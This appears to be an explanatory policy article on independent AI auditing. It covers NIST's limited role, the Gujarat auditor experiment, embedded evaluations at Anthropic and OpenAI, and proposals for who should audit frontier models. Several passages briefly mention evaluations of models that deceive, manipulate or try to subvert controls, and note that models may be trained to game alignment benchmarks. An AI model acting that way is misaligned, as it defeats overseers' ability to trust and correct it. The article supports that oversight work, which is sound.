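# Independent AI auditing by public standards bodies such as NIST: roles, limits and enforcement

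## What is an independent AI audit, and what does NIST do?

In an independent AI audit, a party with no stake in the result examines an AI system, or the company that develops it, against stated criteria. The criteria might cover accuracy, bias, security or how the company manages risk. They can come from a law, a contract or a standard (a published document of agreed requirements, methods or guidance).

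Debates in the United States about who should audit AI systems often involve the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement institute within the Department of Commerce. NIST could audit the systems itself, the government could license private auditors, or NIST could only write the standards that auditors apply. NIST currently does some of this standards writing. It also houses an AI center, known since the fall of 2026 as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which tests some of the most capable models but has no power to keep them off the market.

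### Three ways to check a hiring model

Suppose a software company sells a model that scores job applicants from 0 to 100, and a supermarket chain wants to buy it. The chain worries that the model marks down older people. NIST, in *Conformity Assessment Basics*, sorts the possible checkers by their place in the sale:

- The first party is the supplier. The software company runs the model on test applications that differ only in the applicant's age and compares the scores. If the result is good enough, it can issue what ANSI, the private American National Standards Institute, lists as a supplier's declaration of conformity: the company's own assurance that its product meets the requirements.
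- The second party is the purchaser. The chain can run the model on applications it received last year and see whom the model would have turned away.
- The third party is an outside firm with no interest in the deal between the other two.

Only the outside firm's check is an independent audit. The chain's or the software company's check may be more informative, since the chain has real applicants for its own jobs and the software company knows how it trained the model, but strangers have more reason to believe the outside firm's. ANSI treats a testing laboratory as independent if it has no interest in the product's supplier and no interest in the product as a user. A firm that the software company picks, pays and can drop meets that condition only if the condition is interpreted loosely.

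All three checks are forms of conformity assessment, the general term for any procedure that shows whether a product, process or organization meets stated requirements. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a NIST primer, break the procedure into steps. With invented numbers, the outside firm's audit of the hiring model would go like this:

1. A standard sets the requirement. Say it allows an average gap of two points between applicants aged 30 and 60 who are otherwise identical.
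2. The firm gathers evidence. It scores 5,000 pairs of applications and finds a gap of 1.4 points.
3. The firm decides whether that evidence is enough to show that the model meets the requirement.
4. The firm issues an attestation, a formal statement of the result. An attestation by a third party is a certification, so the software company can declare conformity but cannot certify itself.
5. The firm comes back at intervals to see whether the statement still holds, which the primer calls surveillance. If the software company retrains the model in March, the figure of 1.4 describes a product it no longer sells.

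A test therefore supplies evidence but does not give a verdict. AI researchers usually call their tests evaluations. These measure what a model can do or how it behaves, and many have no pass mark. An audit may use evaluations as evidence, along with documents and interviews. Carnahan and Phelps use "audit" more narrowly, for one way of gathering evidence alongside testing and inspection, but in AI policy the word usually includes the verdict as well.

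Accreditation is formal recognition that an auditor or laboratory is competent to do a given kind of assessment. Testing laboratories, for instance, can show their competence against an international standard, ISO/IEC 17025. If an accreditation body approves the outside firm, the supermarket chain has evidence that the firm is competent but has learned nothing yet about the hiring model.

An audit depends heavily on how its standard is written. Carnahan and Phelps use a water pipe to distinguish two kinds of standard. A performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and leaves the material to the manufacturer, while a design standard might require copper of a certain gauge. They prefer performance standards where possible because these leave room for new designs. For the hiring model, a limit on the score gap is a performance standard, and a rule that the software must delete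 birth dates before scoring is a design standard. The model could meet that design standard and still infer age from a graduation year. An audit is also limited by what the standard covers. In the primer's example, a coffee pot passes a standard for its electrical cord, but nobody has checked the heating element. Similarly, an audit of age bias doesn't test for disability bias.

### From the standard to the penalty

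Conformity with a standard differs from compliance with a law. ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for this field, leaves out compliance altogether, according to notes reproduced in NIST's lexicon. For an audit to have consequences, someone has to link conformity to legal compliance, which usually takes several organizations. The table follows the hiring model through each role in this chain and shows NIST's position beside it.

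| Role | In the hiring example | NIST's position on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Write the standard | A standards organization fixes the permitted score gap | NIST must support and take part in this work, and it publishes voluntary guidance of its own |
| Accredit the auditor | An accreditation body examines the audit firm | NIST accredits laboratories in some fields, but its AI statute assigns it no such task for AI auditors |
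| Audit | The firm tests the model and reads the company's records | NIST may support research on audit methods; CAISSI evaluates models, with US developers taking part by agreement |
| Receive the report | The software company, the chain, perhaps a regulator or the public | The AI statute obliges no company to send NIST an audit report |
| Punish | A regulator or a court, or the chain if it cancels the contract | None |

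Other federal agencies hold several of these roles at once. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, compares this with the looser arrangements for AI. So Congress chose the division of labor in the table for AI, and could change it.

### What Congress asked NIST to do

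Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and renamed it in 1988. Its core work is measurement science, which covers calibration, reference materials and test methods. NIST has long described itself as a "non-regulatory federal agency". According to *NIST*, an overview by the engineers' professional association IEEE, this means the institute does not regulate industries or force them to follow standards.

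Congress set out NIST's AI work in section 278h–1 of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, which dates from January 2021 and was amended in 2022. NIST must advance standards and guidelines for AI, support guidelines for testing training data and applications for bias, and participate in the development of AI standards. Its director "may" also support research and voluntary standards on a long list of subjects, including "auditing mechanisms and benchmarks", which is the section's only mention of auditing. The director may also set up testbeds to study how AI systems fail. Nothing in the section lets NIST enter a company, demand its records, license an auditor or fine anyone.

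The same section led to the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which NIST published in 2023 as general guidance on how organizations should find and handle the risks of their AI systems. Congress specified that the framework be voluntary and not require anyone to use particular technology products. It is voluntary even for federal agencies. In May 2026, Lieu (2026), a Democratic congressman from California, introduced a bill that would require them to use it.

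A voluntary document can have legal effect when a law or contract refers to it. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes state legislatures that point AI developers toward the AI RMF or ISO 42001, an international standard for how a company manages its AI. Similarly, the supermarket chain's contract could let it refuse to pay for a hiring model unless the vendor follows the AI RMF. NIST gains no authority in either case. The state enforces its law and the chain enforces its contract, possibly without NIST's knowledge.

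### Private standards organizations

Most standards that auditors use come from outside government. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are non-governmental bodies whose members are national standards organizations and committees, with ANSI representing the United States at ISO. CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts, and the European Commission can ask them to write standards in support of EU law. All four work by consensus among members, and none of them can fine a company. These bodies also define the vocabulary of auditing. An ISO committee prepared the current edition of ISO/IEC 17000, which added formal definitions of "impartiality" and "independence" to those in the 2004 edition (ISO, 2020).

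NIST participates in these organizations. It coordinates the federal government's positions on AI standards and has published "crosswalks" that match parts of the AI RMF to ISO/IEC documents, so that a company using one can find the corresponding parts of the other. In a pilot project on "zero drafts", NIST staff write the first version of a standard, take public comments and then hand the text to a private standards organization to finish. By March 2026, according to a slide presentation by NIST (2026), the agency had released outlines for two of these drafts, one on testing AI systems and one on documenting datasets and models.

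The difference matters because a government can rewrite its own guidance. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF, and the March 2026 slides list a revised framework as forthcoming. A president has no such direct authority over an ISO committee. But the companies whose products a standard covers often supply the experts who draft it, so privately drafted standards are open to industry influence.

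### One AI center, three names

Two parts of NIST do most of its AI work. The Information Technology Laboratory studies how to measure whether AI systems are trustworthy and handles much of the standards work. The AI center, which has had three names in three years, evaluates the most capable American and foreign models and writes guidelines for such evaluations. It is the part of NIST that most resembles an auditor.

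It began as the US AI Safety Institute. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a secondary wiki, dates the institute's announcement to the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and notes that it lacked direct regulatory authority. The institute signed agreements with the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Official announcements from the period, such as NIST's introduction of a taskforce on AI and national security, place the institute at NIST.

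In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the secretary complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had never had the power to limit anyone. The statement gave the center six tasks:

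- develop guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons;
- assess American and adversary AI systems and the state of international competition;
- look for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
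- coordinate evaluations with other federal agencies;
- represent US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

Accounts of how much this changed differ in emphasis. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported a shift toward the potential of commercial AI and support for light-touch regulation, but said testing would continue. FedScoop judged the primary role "more or less the same". The last of the six tasks makes the center an advocate for American companies abroad as well as an examiner of their models, which would be an odd combination for an independent auditor. The statement said CAISI would "continue to operate within NIST".

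The third name followed an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on September 29, 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order replaces "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, across the executive branch. It defines the new term using the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence and does not change any statutes (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The Commerce Department would therefore call a hiring model "Super Intelligence" in a press release, though the law that governs NIST still uses "artificial intelligence". By October 12, Reuters was using the name CAISSI (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

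NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks as the 2025 text, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other notable change is that the center now works on standards with "NIST staff", where the 2025 text named the Information Technology Laboratory.

That page omits the 2025 assurance about operating within NIST, but the official evidence still puts the center there. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a notice of November 24, calls it "NIST CAISSI" and asks for comments on a draft about measuring how much a model helps people with a task. The draft has a NIST publication number. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became the center's acting head in July 2026 (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*) and still held both posts in November. It is less clear who controls the center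 day to day. ABC News cited two former officials who said the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and Reuters relayed a report in October that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House.

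## Why not let AI companies choose and pay their own auditors?

Suppose the software company with the hiring model suspects that the age gap in its scores is about 2.3 points, just over the permitted two. It asks three audit firms for quotes and hires the one that sounds most relaxed about borderline results. That firm knows that if it fails the model, it will probably lose next year's contract and other vendors will hear about it. Even without a bribe, the firm can pick a more favorable sample of applications or let the company explain away the worst results.

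The main argument for giving a public body some role is that an auditor gains from leniency if the company it judges also picks and pays it. Neither side has much reason to change that arrangement. Making audits compulsory would not solve the problem unless the law also settled who chooses the auditor, because a company could still shop around for a lenient one. In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which like NIST is part of the Commerce Department, said the government should require independent audits of high-risk AI systems, meaning those that directly affect people's rights and safety, Axios reported. Congress has not enacted such a requirement.

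Concern for reputation can keep company-paid auditors honest only if buyers can find out that a certificate was wrong. This limits the usual counterargument, which is that audit firms will protect their names because careful buyers put little value on a certificate from a firm that passes everyone. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. This is suggestive at best, since the agencies could differ in other ways. The paper's own evidence is stronger because it comes from a randomized experiment.

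### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly environmental audits from plants with high pollution potential. Each plant in the category studied hired and paid a private audit firm. Its staff visited the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

The rules were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and could decertify a firm that filed inaccurate reports. Yet plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some people in the trade said a report could be bought for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). At such prices, some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements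 they reported.

Working with the regulator, the researchers studied all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under new terms for the 2009 and 2010 audits, while the other 240 carried on as before. The new terms had four parts:

- **Assignment:** The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that firm.
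- **Payment:** The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool, whatever it reported. In the first year this was 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- **Back-checks:** Staff from engineering colleges turned up unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Accuracy pay:** In the second year the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

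Under the old terms, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new terms, such false reports were 23 percentage points less likely, a fall of about 80%.

A survey about six months after the last audits found that plants under the new terms also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the biggest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

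Some audit firms worked under both sets of terms at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues still found the improvement when they compared each firm's audits under one set of terms with its audits under the other. The same firm reported more truthfully at one plant than at another, so the terms seem to have mattered more than which firm did the audit.

The experiment introduced all four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that accuracy pay helped on its own. The researchers argue that the changes depend on each other. Without back-checks, a plant could top up the auditor's fee in return for a good report. Without random assignment, back-checks would be weak, because a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor get rehired. If the fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements, even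 a randomly assigned auditor has a reason to skip them.

### What carries over to AI

The hiring model resembles a Gujarat plant in most relevant ways. Its vendor picks and pays the auditor, and someone else can measure the age gap again. A public body could have a second laboratory score the same 5,000 pairs of applications and see whether it also gets 1.4 points. In one respect this would work better than in Gujarat, because a vendor can keep an exact copy of the model that the first firm tested, while a plant's emissions could change between the audit and the back-check.

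Audits of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, are harder to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies do report results on alignment benchmarks (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend), but training may just have taught the models to do well on those tests. If two competent evaluators can honestly disagree, a mismatch between them is poor evidence that either was lenient. Paying auditors for accuracy could backfire, since an auditor would earn more by guessing what the back-checker would report.

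The market for AI audits is also much smaller. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms served the Gujarat plants. Only a handful of companies train frontier models and few organizations can assess them, so a random draw would be from a small pool of auditors, some with past ties to the company being audited.

I would be most hesitant to apply the effect on pollution to AI audits with no regulator behind them. Plants presumably cleaned up because the state could fine them, close them or cut off their electricity.

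 An accurate report on an AI model would carry no such threat by itself, so more truthful audits might not lead to safer models.

### Who picks, pays and edits today

Unlike auditors under the old Gujarat system, the best-known outside assessors of frontier AI developers take no fee for their assessments. The companies still choose the assessors and control what they see and much of what they can publish.

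Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The six-member team has company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic itself selected METR, along with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

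METR took no payment for the assessment it published in November, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did supply free tokens for using its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. METR can afford to work without payment, as it reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

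Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, for the French technology site Clubic, that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. However, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment of how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR staff spent over eleven weeks on the assessment and held about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions and say where they rested on redacted material, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning.

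Redactions don't always matter this much. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

Some evidence also suggests that METR will contradict a company it reviews. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR also said publicly that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a kind of finding that a Gujarat auditor hoping to be rehired would have been unlikely to volunteer.

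OpenAI's program is newer and mostly narrower. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can ask them to delay publication as well as redact confidential information.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out that nonprofit's terms in unusual detail. Its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation:

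- OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace.
- OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions. Transluce can say publicly if these meaningfully affected its conclusions.
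- Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the complete version.

Transluce itself says this is not comparable to employee-like access.

Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to its report *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) quotes further terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

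Unlike the others, Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Critics have focused on the assessors' access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and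 that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list.

These assessors have less reason than a Gujarat auditor to worry about fees, but they still need companies to give them access again. Transluce, for example, intends to follow its pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, and it has not finalized the details with OpenAI. That gives Transluce some reason to be tactful in its first report, even though it charges no fee. Its promise to publish any requests that OpenAI refuses is a partial remedy, because it gives OpenAI more reason to agree to them.

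Some of this work may also not count as auditing. An earlier note, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, says METR never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Apollo's work comes closer to an audit because it tests stated claims, such as the claim that training did not reward subversion. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

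### A clearinghouse between company and auditor

The American proposal closest to the Gujarat reforms comes from the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group. Its *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) calls for a federal body to stand between AI developers and private audit firms. The clearinghouse would accredit the firms against minimum standards, with direct government oversight. Developers would pay into an opt-in fee system, which would fund the audits and help new firms enter the market. The clearinghouse would decide which firm audits which developer.

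The group does not want a federal agency to do the audits itself, partly because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened agencies' independence and expertise. But an administration that can pressure an agency's auditors can presumably also pressure the clearinghouse officials who accredit and assign private auditors, although those officials would not write the findings.

| Feature | Gujarat's new terms | Proposed clearinghouse | Embedded assessments now |
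|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Researchers, at random | The clearinghouse, as a neutral intermediary | The AI company |
| Who pays | A central pool that the researchers raised | Developers, through opt-in fees | METR (at Anthropic) and Transluce take no payment; the company supplies computing resources |
| Who approves auditors | The state regulator | The clearinghouse, through accreditation | The AI company |
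| Check on the auditor's work | Unannounced repeats of 20% of readings | Government oversight of audit firms | Outside readers, who see redacted reports |
| Reward for accuracy | Higher fee in the second year | Not among the four main recommendations | Reputation |
| Duty to take part | Yes, under a court-ordered scheme | Fees are opt-in | None; the company volunteers |

The clearinghouse would adopt Gujarat's changes to how auditors are assigned and, in part, to how they are paid. Of the clearinghouse's features, accreditation gets the least support from Gujarat, where auditors were already certified when 29% of their audits contained false passes. The group's four main recommendations don't include back-checks or pay for accuracy, but a clearinghouse with oversight powers could add them for systems like the hiring model, where a second measurement can meaningfully check the first.

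The opt-in fees look like the weakest point. A developer with something to hide has the most reason to stay out. Even in Gujarat, where a plant that filed no audit risked closure, roughly three in ten eligible plants filed nothing in a given year. With so few frontier developers, one large company might also supply much of the clearinghouse's budget. Its threat to leave would then put some of the same pressure on the clearinghouse that a client puts on an auditor today, whereas no single plant in Gujarat could have made the pool fail by leaving.

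### The case for competing private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have argued for a different arrangement that they call regulatory markets. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators that can achieve them. AI companies must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government withdraws the license of any that fall short. The nonprofit Fathom promotes a version of this idea called independent verification organizations (IVOs). The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would have the government license IVOs.

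Hadfield gave the main argument in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). Hadfield says that the government can't just fund its own AI center to run the tests because "the tests don't exist yet." Somebody has to invent them quickly and then reinvent them as models improve. According to Hadfield, the strongest independent work comes from a few small groups, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. A guaranteed market would attract money and talent. Hadfield also wants verification of catastrophic risks to be mandatory, with the government, not the company, deciding what risk is acceptable. At least on participation, this is stricter than a clearinghouse with opt-in fees.

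Gujarat already had something like a regulatory market before the experiment. The state set the pollution limits and certified the auditors, and the plants chose among them. Because the plants wanted to buy a passing result, competition pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing one.

A supporter could blame lax supervision by Gujarat's regulator, which believed the audits were useless and reviewed them mostly as a formality, so bad auditors had little to fear. A government that watched auditors closely might get better results even if companies still chose and paid them. The experiment doesn't rule this out, since it didn't test back-checks on auditors that the plants had chosen. But Duflo and colleagues expected that combination to be weak because auditors would still want to be rehired.

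If, as Hadfield assumes, nobody yet has good tests for catastrophic risk, the government will struggle to tell a verifier with a clever new method from one that is merely lenient, and it can't wait for a catastrophe to find out. This is much less of a problem for the hiring model, because an agency could measure the age gap itself and withdraw the license of a verifier that kept getting it wrong.

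Assigning auditors also has a drawback: a firm that gets its clients by assignment has less reason to improve its methods. Gujarat's remedy was to pay auditors for accuracy, but that requires a way to measure accuracy, which AI auditing lacks. As a compromise, verifiers could compete for accreditation and a larger share of the work, while the clearinghouse decides who audits whom. In Gujarat, the researchers allotted plants according to how many certified teams each firm had. To reward better methods, a clearinghouse could allot audits partly according to each firm's record, such as the flaws it had found that others missed.

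## Which parts of an audit should a public body do itself?

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would send every audit to a private firm. Private firms are better suited to some audit tasks than others. Anyone with a background in compliance can check whether a company keeps a proper list of its risks. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon requires biologists, close access to the model and secure storage for the results.

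*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares how nine other industries divide up auditing, in search of a general rule. It recommends that public bodies take a direct part in the most sensitive and intrusive tests of AI models, and that private auditors under public oversight handle simpler tests and most reviews of a company's management and security. This seems a sensible starting point, although the evidence for it is fairly thin and it leaves open who decides whether a company may release a model.

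### How nine industries divide the work

Eight of the cases are American: the airworthiness of civil aircraft, medical software, radio devices, companies' annual reports, ratings of financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defense contractors. The ninth is the European Union's oversight of large online platforms.

The researchers scored each case low, medium or high on seven factors, using a rough stand-in for each. Five of these matter most for the result:

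- Risk uncertainty: how poorly people understand the risk. The stand-in is the length of the relevant international standards and the share of them still in draft.
- Harm to outsiders: how likely and how severe an accident would be, mostly according to the UK government's National Risk Register.
- Verification cost: how invasive the checks are, from a simulation at a desk to an experiment in real use.
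- Information sensitivity: how tightly governments restrict the information that the auditor has to see.
- Market concentration: how far a few firms dominate, on a standard economic index.

Stein and colleagues call the first four factors "criticality". The other two are the rarity of the auditor's skills, measured by salaries, and public attention, measured by Google News results.

They also split each audit into three stages: developing the methods and rules, collecting the evidence, and judging it. Public bodies take part in all three stages for nuclear cybersecurity, aircraft, medical software and online platforms, and in two for defense contractors. In the other four cases, they only help develop the standards. In general, public bodies do more where criticality and market concentration are higher.

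The contrast is clearest between nuclear cybersecurity and radio devices:

| | Cybersecurity at nuclear plants | Approval of radio devices |
|---|---|---|
| Risk uncertainty | Medium | Low |
| Harm to outsiders | High | Low |
| Verification cost | Medium | Medium |
| Information sensitivity | High | High |
| Market concentration | High | Low |
| Who collects evidence | Public bodies and the operators themselves | Private auditors |
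| Who judges it | Public bodies | Private auditors, whom public bodies check |
| Public staff on auditing | About 36 | About 8 |

A nuclear accident could be catastrophic, and the United States has few enough plants for government inspectors to visit them. Radio devices are too numerous and varied for the Federal Communications Commission to test each one, and a faulty one rarely does much harm. One of the eight public employees involved in radio oversight works at NIST, in the program that accredits testing laboratories.

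The study gives aircraft and radio devices the same score for information sensitivity, but its main text describes radio audits as involving less sensitive information. The high score for radio devices comes from the appendix, which cites the same export controls as for aircraft. If the appendix is right, lower sensitivity can't explain why private firms audit radio devices.

Some cases fit the pattern poorly, so a government can't determine its role from the scores alone. Power-grid cybersecurity scores high on both harm and sensitivity, yet the federal regulator does little beyond helping with the standards. Medical software scores low on sensitivity and comes from a fragmented market, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes part in all three stages.

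### From the scores to a rule

Stein and colleagues turn the pattern into three steps:

1. Criticality. If the possible harm is severe or poorly understood, or if checking is costly and involves sensitive information, independence matters most. A public body should do the audit or appoint the auditor. The company should choose its own auditor only if people understand the risks well and the test is standardized.
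2. Efficiency. The next consideration is who already has the staff, skills and access, or could build them fastest. If there are many audits and none needs sensitive information, private firms can do them.
3. Suitable auditor. The government then picks the type of auditor that fits best.

The study describes four types of auditor. A public body can insist on access but is slow to expand. A private auditor appointed by a public body brings specialist skills, but the appointment process is slow and may require security clearances. An auditor chosen by the company is flexible but has a reason to be lenient. The company's own staff know the product best but are the least independent.

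For advanced AI, the researchers consider five kinds of audit at each of the three stages. They expect that every type of auditor could help develop audits and that AI companies might help collect evidence for all five kinds. The table gives their recommendations for the rest of the work. A black-box test uses only a model's inputs and outputs, a white-box test examines its internal workings, and a gray-box test falls in between.

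| Kind of audit | What the auditor does | Who should mainly do it |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Reads documents about how the company manages risk, quality and data | Private auditors under public oversight |
| Security | Tests and inspects the protection of models and data | Private auditors under public oversight, except where the findings could harm the public if they leaked |
| Model: benchmarks | Runs standard sets of questions, usually black-box | Private auditors under public oversight |
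| Model: adversarial tests | Tries to draw out dangerous behavior, often with gray-box or white-box access | For critical risks, a public body or experts it appoints |
| Model: systemic impact | Studies how people use the model and how it affects society | Depends on the risk and the access needed |

The public body's oversight would include accrediting private auditors and penalizing poor work. Under one proposal, a joint team of officials, appointed experts and senior staff from the AI company would run the critical tests. The company's staff would be useful because they know the model, but they should presumably have no vote on the result.

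### A weapons test and a risk file

Before an AI company releases a new model, one audit might test whether the model could help someone with some laboratory training make a dangerous pathogen. Another might check whether the company's risk paperwork is in order.

**Developing the audit.** The weapons test needs less secrecy at this stage than one might expect. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues write in a follow-up memo, *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, that much of the work on biological tests requires no security clearance. A test can measure how well a model explains laboratory methods or troubleshoots an experiment, and neither skill is sensitive in itself. The memo compares four arrangements: a government institute writes the test alone, writes it with contractors, funds outsiders to write it, or leaves it to the AI company. Joint work with contractors seems the best fit, since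 outside biologists could write most of the questions and officials could add what they know from classified material. For the paperwork, the auditor can mostly borrow methods from other industries.

**Collecting the evidence.** In the weapons test, experts spend weeks trying to get useful help from the model. Stein and colleagues estimate that this would take 10 to 100 full-time staff for a month. If the experts succeed, their notes become a guide to misusing the model, which is a good reason to keep the work inside a public body or a team it has vetted. The paperwork review would take one or two people one to four weeks, and they wouldn't need access to the model. They would look for a list of risks ranked by likelihood and impact, the measures against each, and a plan for emergencies.

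Whoever judges the evidence from a model's evaluations has to decide whether the model explains more than any textbook does, because one that doesn't adds little danger. That decision may require classified information. Judging all the evaluation evidence for a model would take 3 to 20 people one month, while judging the governance side would take one person a week or two.

The collection stage alone would therefore take roughly 40 to 430 weeks of staff time for the weapons test and one to eight weeks for the paperwork. Public experts are scarce, so it makes sense to save them for the weapons test.

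The two audits are harder to separate than they look in the grid, though. The risk file will probably list the danger from biological weapons as low, with the weapons test cited as proof. A private auditor can confirm that the file mentions the test and that the right manager signed it, but can't tell whether the conclusion is justified without seeing the test results. The auditor therefore needs either a clearance or a short statement from the public body of what it found.

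Governance audits may also have become more sensitive since 2024. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), from the AI governance research organization GovAI, points out that the risks from frontier models depend on how developers use and govern them internally. It recommends assessing how a company monitors its own AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned, with evaluators reporting at least quarterly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly calls for outside auditors to have deep, secure access to information that companies don't publish. By the logic of the 2024 study, work like this should move toward auditors that a public body appoints, even though much of it falls under governance and security.

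### Would it take hundreds of staff?

Stein and colleagues conclude that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of auditing staff if AI risks stay critical and a few developers keep dominating the market. They based this estimate mainly on staffing at other regulators. For each industry, they estimated how many public employees work on audits, divided that number by the industry's revenue, and multiplied the result by $25 billion, the size of the US generative AI industry in 2024.

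For aviation, 1,822 staff for $63 billion of revenue is about 29 per billion. The same ratio would give AI about 720 staff, within the study's range of 600 to 900. The estimate based on medical devices is 100 to 200, and the one based on nuclear cybersecurity is 1,250 to 2,000. Those based on radio devices, accounting and securities ratings are all below 30. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on which industry AI resembles.

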